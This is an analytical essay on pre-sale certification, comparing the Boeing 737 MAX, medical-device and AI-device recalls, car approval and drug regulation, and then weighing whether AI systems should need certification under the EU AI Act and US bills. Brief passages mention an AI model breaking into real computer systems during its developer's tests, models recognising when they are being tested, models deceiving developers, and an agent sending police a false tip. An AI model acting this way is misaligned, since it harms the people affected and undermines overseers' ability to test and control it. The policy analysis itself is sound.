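The Ethiopian Airlines pilots apparently used those switches too, but the aircraft was already tilted so far nose-down that they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest they turned the motor back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

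Boeing broke the principle that no single failure should be able to destroy an aircraft. It also relied on a rule that lets manufacturers assume pilots will respond promptly and correctly, which failed even though Boeing followed it. That assumption led to the violation by making the hazard look too mild for the single-failure principle to apply. Stricter FAA supervision might have exposed the mistake, but an FAA engineer who followed the agency's guidance could also have accepted the assumption.

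The FAA kept the MAX out of service for 20 months. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors. According to Air101 (2019), MCAS would not operate if their readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would normally activate only once. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

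By the end of 2025 the MAX had a fatal loss rate of 0.27 per million departures, compared with 0.08 for the previous 737 generation, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). Both losses had the same cause, which Boeing has since corrected, so the figure is a poor guide to how safe the aircraft is now. The committee's staff argue that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the system that approved it is fundamentally flawed. Their conclusion is fair for the rules on pilot response, but the fix for the sensor problem was to apply a principle that was already part of certification.

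### Recalls of medical devices

An often-quoted analysis of 113 serious American recalls from 2005 to 2009 is weak evidence that demanding approval makes devices safer. It found that 71 percent of the recalls involved devices cleared through 510(k), a less demanding route based on similarity to an older product. Nearly all devices take that route, so it would account for most recalls even if its devices were safer than average.

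Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, corrected for this by following every device that the FDA authorised through either route from 2008 to 2017:

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Recalled for the most serious dangers | 0.8% | 5.2% |

After allowing for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall risk, and 7.3 times the risk of the most serious kind of recall. The FDA reserves premarket approval for riskier devices and more often requires manufacturers to keep studying them afterward, so these figures don't mean that approval makes devices dangerous. A manufacturer that looks harder for faults finds more of them, so a recall can be a sign of good monitoring.

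Studies within the 510(k) route avoid some of these problems. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices whose makers had cited a predecessor with a serious recall had 6.4 times the risk of a serious recall themselves, compared with similar devices whose makers had not. This suggests that faults or risky designs pass from one generation to the next, and that reviewers could prevent some harm by refusing comparisons with seriously recalled devices.

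Europe used to approve many medical devices without the proof of effectiveness that the United States required. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010. Safety alerts or recalls affected 27 percent of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, compared with 14 percent of the 77 approved first in the United States. After adjustment, the risk was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 6.2.

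This is better evidence for strict checks than the American recall totals, though not proof. The European group includes 103 devices that the United States had not approved at all, and companies may have taken their riskier products to Europe first. The EU has also tightened its rules since then.

### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices and found that 60 had been recalled. Those 60 devices had 182 recall events, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Of the 182 events, 43 percent came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

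A second analysis, by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, covered 903 devices:

| Clinical study before authorisation | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

In the raw figures, companies recalled devices with a clinical study two-thirds less often than devices without one, but the two groups also differed in other ways. Companies recalled 12 percent of products that combined software with hardware, against 2 percent of software-only products. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9 percent for a typical combined product without a clinical study and 3.7 percent for one with a study. The ranges around these estimates overlap heavily. Clinical testing may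 well prevent some recalls, but these data can't show how many.

### American and European cars

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, while in Europe authorities approve each model before sale. In *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles*, Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2018) estimated how often front-seat occupants suffered serious or fatal injuries in cars built for each market. They applied both estimates to the same sets of crashes to reduce the effect of differences in roads and driving.

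| Type of crash | European cars | American cars |
|---|---|---|
| Front or side, as in US crashes | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Front or side, as in EU crashes | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Rollover, as in US crashes | 12.8% | 7.1% |
| Rollover, as in EU crashes | 10.3% | 6.7% |

European cars probably protect people better in front and side crashes, and American cars in rollovers, but the plausible range in every row includes the possibility of no difference. ETSC's *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety*, by a European campaign group, cites the study as showing that European cars are 33 percent safer in common crashes. That roughly matches the first row, but the second row shows only 20 percent. The 33 percent figure also leaves out rollovers.

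The study also can't separate the effect of how cars are checked from the effect of the standards themselves. If approval by an authority were the main factor, European cars should do better in both kinds of crash. The mixed result fits better with differences in what each market requires or what its buyers prefer. The researchers also had too little data on pedestrians, whom European rules protect more than American rules do.

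Volkswagen's diesel cars show that prior approval can miss deliberate cheating. The cars received official emissions approval in Europe and the United States, and the fraud emerged after independent researchers measured their exhaust on ordinary roads.

### The cost of waiting

Thalidomide is one of the clearest cases of a check before sale preventing harm. Most of the birth defects it caused were in Europe, where doctors prescribed it widely. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked the company for more safety data and never approved the drug. There were 17 known American cases, some from samples the company gave to doctors.

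Congress responded in 1962 by also requiring proof that drugs work. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that this had done more harm than good. He used earlier trends to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and found that fewer than half that many did. He saw little sign that the law had kept ineffective drugs off the market, and estimated that it cost patients the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on all their medicines.

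Critics objected that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in countries where the law did not apply. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared new drugs per dollar of research in the United States and Britain. The American figure had fallen about sixfold during the 1960s and the British one about threefold, so regulation could explain only some of the decline. The FDA's review of drugs approved before 1962 also undermined Peltzman's claim about ineffective drugs, since the agency eventually rejected about 1,050 of some 3,400 products.

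Peltzman's result doesn't apply to safety checks in general, because the safety review that stopped thalidomide existed before the law he criticised. His more lasting point is that officials are blamed for approving a dangerous drug but rarely for delaying a good one, because nobody can identify the patients whom earlier approval would have saved.

Later research on faster approval found both benefits and harms. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that speeding up FDA reviews in the 1990s had saved at least 140,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had taken at most 56,000. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported the same year that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Hiring more reviewers can reduce delay without lowering the standard, but a deadline may make them rush.

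Approval also burdens small companies more, relative to their size. Thomas found in 1990 that drug regulation had severely reduced research productivity at smaller firms, while larger ones recovered much of their loss because they faced less competition. In 2017 Ariel Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waited about a third longer than later applicants. Small firms were also less likely to be the first to apply.

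But earlier approval doesn't always mean earlier treatment. A researcher told TCTMD (*Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*) that European doctors often seemed to wait for American trial results before recommending a new device. If so, Europe was saving its companies time partly by relying on evidence that American rules required them to produce.

### Checks before and after sale

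Certification's successes are hard to count because rejected products have no accident record. If reviewers stop five dangerous designs out of 100, accident statistics will cover only the other 95. Companies may also drop bad designs before applying, without regulators ever hearing of them. Thalidomide is unusual because other countries sold the drug while the United States did not approve it, which allows a comparison.

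Checks after sale leave a clearer record, but people have to be exposed to the product first. Half of the recalls in Ren and colleagues' study came more than 15 months after authorisation. More than half of the recall events that Lee and colleagues examined were still unresolved when their study ended.

Regulators can also be slow to act on a warning. After the first MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

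The evidence on lawsuits is weaker still. In 2010 the legal scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reviewed studies of cars, small aircraft and vaccines, and found little sign that product liability had made them safer. Other scholars replied that such studies could easily miss the effect, and that lawsuits also compensate victims. Approval can even weaken liability, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that premarket approval protects medical device makers from many claims under state law. A patient may therefore have less chance of compensation for a device that the FDA examined closely.

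In 2020, Matthew Grennan and Robert Town compared the value of early access with that of prior testing for stents, which hold heart arteries open. They estimated that American testing requirements were close to the level with the greatest overall benefit, and that Europe would gain from requiring more testing. Stents are well suited to testing before sale because their design stays fixed and doctors can count the arteries that close again.

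## Should AI systems need certification before they are released?

European law will soon require certification for some uses of AI, although it lets most makers certify their own systems. The United States has no such requirement for AI in general, and the main bill before Congress would not create one.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats a system as high-risk in either of two situations. The AI may be part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, or be such a product itself, like software that reads scans. Or somebody may use it in one of eight sensitive areas, which include hiring, education, policing and border control. The maker of a high-risk system must complete a "conformity assessment" before selling it:

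| System | Who checks it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices | The outside body that examines the product | 2 August 2028 |
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces | The maker, if it fully follows official technical standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven sensitive areas | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
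| General-purpose models | Nobody | 2 August 2025, for other duties |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will therefore certify its own product. It must analyse the risks, examine its training data for bias, keep records, make human oversight possible and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an "acceptable" residual risk but sets no figures, so the company largely decides what those words mean. Authorities can inspect the product afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

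The dates for high-risk systems come from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU adopted in mid-2026. It postponed the rules for the eight sensitive areas by 16 months (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*) and those for AI inside products by a year. The European Commission had proposed a delay mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. Makers need those standards to know what they have to show, since the Act contains no figures.

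Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the EU only delayed its excessive demands on high-risk systems instead of easing them. A Korean report, 송 (2026), *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, cites an estimate that compliance costs €29,300 per system per year. That is a small expense for a large company, but about a tenth of annual revenue for a startup that brings in €300,000.

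The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that general-purpose models have separate rules because the Act regulates them by their capabilities rather than their uses. Every developer must document its model. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then also test the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Nobody has to approve a model before its release, but the Commission can order the developer to withdraw it. A hospital supplier that builds a diagnostic tool on such a model still has to get the tool certified.

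The two kinds of rule can also overlap, as with a factory robot whose camera stops its arm when a hand comes near. European machinery law requires an outside check of safety components that learn from data, and the AI Act would have added its own assessment of the same camera. Manufacturers complained about having to satisfy both laws, and under the 2026 amendments the Commission is to write the AI requirements for machines into machinery law instead.

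### A bill in Congress and a draft from Anthropic

In the United States, some states regulate the most advanced models directly. California, for example, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The main federal bill of 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would impose similar duties nationwide. It covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. All their developers would have to do the first two of these things, and larger companies the others as well:

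1. Publish a report on each new model, including any risk assessments, before or at the moment of release.
2. Report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model, within 72 hours.
3. Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an auditor every year to check whether the company follows it.
4. Hire a verification organisation with a government licence to judge, at least every six months, whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

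The last duty applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. None of the four duties amounts to certification before sale, since a company could publish its report and release the model at the same time. The government could step in later. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time on a full finding, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

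The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Britain's HSE sets a limit of one in 5,000 years for accidents of about that size, but the bill sets no maximum frequency. Under the bill, a company's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That is a weak standard for a product with very large benefits. If a model brings $100 billion in benefits a year, and preventing a death is worth $10 million, the benefits equal 10,000 prevented deaths. The model could then pass with almost a 1 percent annual chance of an accident that kills a million people. Medical regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but for one use at a time, and the patients who bear the risk usually receive the benefit. The Commerce Department could make the test stricter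 when it writes the detailed rules.

Officials could raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally capable models with half as much computing each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in three years, and the bill would not cover it.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe its main provisions:

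| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Not required | Not required |
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence and must show independence from the AI industry | Only have to register |
| Standards for evaluators | Commerce Department sets them | Commerce Department may not set them |
| Evaluator finds imminent danger | Reports it within 72 hours | Reports it within 72 hours |
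| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| State laws on frontier AI safety | Overrides them | Overrides them, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who warns that evaluators without standards would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because each developer would still choose its own verifier. The Act does require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier has checked turn out to pose unacceptable risks that it failed to report.

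Under Anthropic's draft, the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model on the market. Involving a court is reasonable because an official who can shut down a company's main product could use that power against a political opponent. But the FRONTIER Act deals with this by requiring a written finding, limiting how long each order lasts and giving the company a quick hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order. If a catastrophe is imminent, it makes more sense to stop the model first and argue about the order afterwards.

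Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft is better on company security and on the risks of AI that automates AI research. The company called its proposals "sensible policies", but after the criticism it promised to revise the wording on state laws.

In November, three other House members published an outline of a stricter bill that would let states go beyond the federal rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs defended it by saying, "No industry gets to police itself". American carmakers, however, certify their own brakes. The proposal closest to certification before sale is a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push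 federal oversight into frontier AI*).

None of these bills is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached a full House vote by mid-September. That month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation.

### The argument for certification

People often argue that AI should need certification because it can cause harm and nobody can guarantee that it is free of errors. The lack of a guarantee adds nothing to this argument, because no certified product has one either. A stronger argument needs different premises:

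1. Some AI systems can seriously harm people.
2. The people at risk can't judge the danger for themselves.
3. Developers have reasons to release a system before they have enough evidence that it is safe.
4. An outside examiner could tell before release whether the system is safe enough.
5. Checking first would do more good than acting after harm occurs.
6. Therefore, these systems should need certification before release.

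The first premise is true of a system that steers a car but not of one that suggests film titles, so it supports certifying only some uses of AI. Listing the right uses in advance is difficult. For example, an agent that fills in web forms, like the one that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, would probably fall outside the EU's eight sensitive areas.

The second premise is weaker for buyers than for everyone else. A hospital can test a scan reader on its own patients before paying for it, but patients, job applicants and pedestrians can't test the AI systems that affect them, and some may not know that an AI is involved.

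The letter about competitive pressure from more than 1,300 AI company employees supports the third premise. Lawsuits and bad publicity counteract that pressure, but mostly when victims can trace the harm to the company. The premise is a good reason to have an outsider check the company's evidence, but it doesn't settle whether that check should come before or after release.

Certification therefore depends on whether examiners can measure how often a system fails. They can test an AI system that reads medical scans by counting its mistakes on a few thousand new scans. Counting doesn't work for rare catastrophes. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system causes a disaster less than once in 5,000 years, testers would have to run it for about 15,000 years without one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticizes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, arguing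 that its tests for severe risks and its outside audits depend on methods that do not yet exist.

The fifth premise depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. If a chatbot runs on its developer's computers, the developer can correct it for every user within hours, so acting after release is more attractive than it is for cars. If the developer publishes the model's weights, people can keep copies that nobody can recall. Waiting for evidence is also a bad policy for a disaster that might kill millions of people.

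Examiners are good at measuring frequent small errors, but developers can often correct those after release. Catastrophes are the best reason to check a system in advance, but they are also the hardest errors to check for. The argument for certification before release is therefore strongest for errors that are common enough to count but permanently harm the person affected, such as a missed cancer or a driverless car hitting a cyclist. Regulators already examine many products that can fail in this way.

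### A certificate without a stated use or a number

A certificate has to specify what a product can be trusted to do, and in what conditions. Suppose a regulator certified a chatbot as "safe" without naming a use. A pharmacist who wanted to check doses with it still wouldn't know whether it was safe for that, because the examiners might have tested it only on essays and recipes.

A numerical limit on failures is less essential. Regulators approve aircraft software without estimating how often it will fail, and Natan Levy and Gadi Perl's proposal to certify AI by a maximum failure rate is one possible method. A certificate does need a condition that a product could fail to meet. Requiring a model to be "responsible" would exclude nothing, but examiners can check a rule that it must run without an internet connection.

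Even though nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, a regulator can still certify that it has safeguards against a specific harm. For example, the regulator could require that an AI shopping agent never lose a customer more than $100. The developer could meet this requirement with an ordinary payment limit at the bank, and examiners could check the limit without knowing how often the agent chooses the wrong product. The agent's error rate would still matter to customers, but the limit would hold even if that rate doubled.

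This method is much harder to apply to harmful information. A payment limit can't stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison, so examiners would have to rely on experts who try to extract the instructions. Even if the experts fail, a more skilled attacker might succeed, so the certificate should state how hard the experts tried.

### Comparing extinction with a nuclear meltdown

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued in interviews that society already has a standard for catastrophic risk. Regulators tolerate roughly a one-in-a-million chance per year that a nuclear power station melts down, while heads of AI companies have put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly".

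Dividing 25 percent by one in a million gives 250,000, but the two figures have different units because the nuclear figure is per reactor per year and Amodei gave no period for his. If the 25 percent covers the next 20 years and the risk is the same each year, that is about 1.4 percent a year.

The word "meltdown" also causes trouble. The US benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 per year, and one in a million is the benchmark for a large release of radioactive material. Finally, an AI catastrophe would affect the whole world, which has about 440 reactors. Each correction shrinks the gap:

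| AI risk | Nuclear risk | AI risk ÷ nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, no period stated | Large release from one reactor, 1 in a million a year | 250,000 |
| 1.4% a year | Large release from one reactor, 1 in a million a year | 14,000 |
| 1.4% a year | Core damage at one reactor, 1 in 10,000 a year | 140 |
| 1.4% a year | Core damage at any of 440 reactors, 4.4% a year | 0.3 |

Judging by the last line, society appears to tolerate a higher risk of a meltdown than of an AI catastrophe. This doesn't refute Russell, because the two disasters differ greatly in size. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, whereas extinction would kill about 8 billion people. A 1.4 percent annual risk of extinction means an average of more than 110 million deaths a year. Even if the true risk were a thousand times smaller, the average would be nearly three times the number of Americans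 who die on the roads each year.

The case for a strict limit on extinction risk therefore depends on the size of the disaster rather than the ratio that people usually quote. The 25 percent figure is also an opinion, and Amodei's words could describe disasters far short of extinction. Nuclear engineers estimate risk by combining the failure rates of pumps and valves, and they can check their estimates against thousands of years of combined reactor experience. Nobody has anything similar for extinction. A regulator could adopt Russell's limit now, but no developer could show that its model met it. Russell might answer that a company unable to show this shouldn't release the model. Supporters of that rule should defend it as a ban, because it would block releases until the science improves.

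### An FDA for AI

In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed a new agency that would keep certain algorithms off the market until trials by their makers had shown the algorithms to be safe and effective. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licences. Supporters like the FDA model because it puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas in ordinary product law an injured customer or an official usually has to show that the product is defective.

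Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA for decades, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments, and the government decides, partly from the results, whether the company may sell the product. A major strength of this system is that it produces evidence companies might otherwise have little reason to pay for. But Carpenter and Ezell see four ways in which it fits frontier AI badly.

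Regulators would struggle to define the product if they certified AI systems the way they certify drugs. A drug is the same molecule in every packet, whereas a model's abilities can change when somebody retrains it or connects it to new tools. A drug trial can count deaths and strokes, but nobody knows all the harms to look for in an AI system. Testing could also endanger more people. A trial of a bad drug with 500 volunteers endangers those 500, but a model that released malicious code during a trial could harm people outside it. Finally, one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it, so it isn't clear which of them should apply for approval.

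These objections are much weaker for a finished product with one purpose. The software that checks photographs for diabetic eye disease has a fixed model, a single manufacturer and a known list of harms, and the FDA approved it. For frontier models, Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from narrower AI rules and improving the tests. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do if a dangerous model arrives before the tests are ready.

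Other critics worry about delay. If a developer finishes a new version every 120 days and each review takes 90, the newest version will be waiting for approval three-quarters of the time. The delay could harm users if the new version corrects a dangerous fault in the old one. Regulators could approve some changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical AI, but a new frontier model may have abilities that nobody planned.

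A rule that applies only at release would also leave a company free to use the model internally before then. Claude's break-ins to real computer systems happened during Anthropic's own tests and did not involve any customer. The FRONTIER Act handles this better than a release test would, because its verifiers must also examine how a company uses its models internally.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2023 that licensing would be neither feasible nor effective. As training gets cheaper, more developers can build a model of a given ability, so regulators would have to police a growing group. Licensing could also leave a few companies in control of the market, and then a flaw in one model would affect the many products built on it.

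The second point is a real drawback, because AI models already often make the same mistakes, but it depends on who needs the licence. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would fall only on companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so a startup would not have to meet them. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed mandatory outside reviews. OpenAI may take the risks seriously, or it may expect to cope with the rules more easily than its rivals, so the endorsement is poor evidence of whether the rules would be good for the public.

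The final worry is that people would trust a certificate too much. If 1 model in 20 had a dangerous flaw and examiners caught four out of five of these, about 1 certified model in 100 would be dangerous. But if companies responded by giving certified models control of five times as many important systems, the total harm would be about the same as without certification. Examiners can reduce this problem by publishing what they didn't test as well as what they did.

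### Other ways to reduce the harm

Certification competes with several other policies, and each needs different evidence:

| Policy | Evidence it needs | Whom it protects best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying particular uses | Tests on realistic cases | Patients, passengers and others affected by that use | Uses that nobody listed |
| Licensing developers | Records of a company's security, staff and procedures | The public, against careless companies | A careful company can still release a dangerous model |
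| Safety cases | A written argument, and reviewers able to criticise it | The public, against the hazards it covers | Hazards that nobody thought of |
| Staged release | Close monitoring of early users | Later users | Early users, and harm that nobody can reverse |
| Incident reporting | Someone who notices the incident and reports it | People who might suffer the next one | The first victims |
| Liability and insurance | Proof of who caused the harm and how much it cost | Victims who can identify a company able to pay | Disasters that cost more than the company is worth |

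A safety case is the most promising way to assess catastrophic risks, because it doesn't require counting catastrophes. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe four arguments a developer could make about a frontier model. The developer could argue that the model can't cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even though it could cause one, or that a trustworthy AI adviser considers it safe.

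The easiest safety argument to test is that a model is unable to cause serious harm. If a model can't solve simple hacking exercises, it is unlikely to be able to shut down a power grid. This argument no longer holds as models improve, and the developer then has to show that its controls work or that the model can be trusted. Trustworthiness is especially difficult to show because some models can recognise when they are being tested. Controls are a better basis for a safety case, since engineers can deliberately attack them and repair what breaks. Like a car's second brake circuit, they also limit the harm when the main system fails.

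Staged release is better suited to catching common errors than rare ones. If someone checks the results, a trial with a few thousand uses will probably reveal a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses. It would almost certainly miss a much rarer fault, even one that could kill thousands of people.

Incident reports can help regulators understand rare disasters a little better, because near misses are more common than disasters. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report four kinds of incident, three of them even if no harm occurs: theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. But companies would not normally have to report a chatbot that recommended a fatal dose to one patient. Regulators who want to learn about everyday errors would need a separate reporting system, such as the one for medical devices.

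Liability covers small errors better than large ones. The EU's revised product liability law treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. Victims will have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Even so, a person who loses money because of a bad answer may find the lawsuit more expensive than the loss.

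A company that causes a catastrophe may be unable to pay for the damage. If a company worth $1 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year. But the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. The threat of a lawsuit would give it little reason to spend $10 million a year on safeguards, even if they removed the whole risk. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay for some of the risk in advance.

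Lawmakers could also require insurance. American nuclear operators must insure each site for $500 million, and a shared industry fund brings the total to about $16 billion. Insurers have money at stake, so they have a strong reason to inspect the companies they cover. But they set their prices from past losses, and there is no record of losses from AI catastrophes. Insurers could price a chatbot's everyday mistakes within a few years, but for a catastrophe they would have to rely on the same uncertain estimates as a regulator.
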